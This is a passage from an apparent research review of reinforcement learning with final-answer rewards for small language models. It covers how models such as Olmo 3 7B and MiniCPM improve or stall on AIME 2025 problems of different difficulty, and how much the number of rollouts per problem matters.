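*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) divided the 30 problems of AIME 2025 into three groups by how often Olmo 3 7B solved them before training. The model's average success rate was 22.7% on the easy group, 3.8% on the medium group and zero on the hard group, with 32 attempts per problem. Most of the improvement during the reinforcement learning run came from the easy group. The overall average rose steadily, but by the end the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard problems. It might have solved some of them with more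 attempts.

Large groups are less consistently associated with success. Pu and colleagues used 16 or 32 rollouts per problem and BroRL used 512, but the MiniCPM model gained 13 percentage points with groups of eight before it stalled. Large groups matter less for a model that succeeds on most problems than for one that succeeds on one attempt in twenty.

These projects show that final-answer rewards can improve small models. They provide much less evidence about small models that almost never succeed, because the models that improved either started with a useful success rate or received examples, easier problems or answers that helped them reach one. None of the projects trained a small and a large model side by side, so they cannot show whether smaller models are more likely to stall.

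The stalls also do not all support the same explanation. Verma's 14B model had few successes to learn from, which fits the scarcity account. The 2B MiniCPM model stopped improving while it was solving about three quarters of AIME 2025, so a lack of successes was probably not its main problem.
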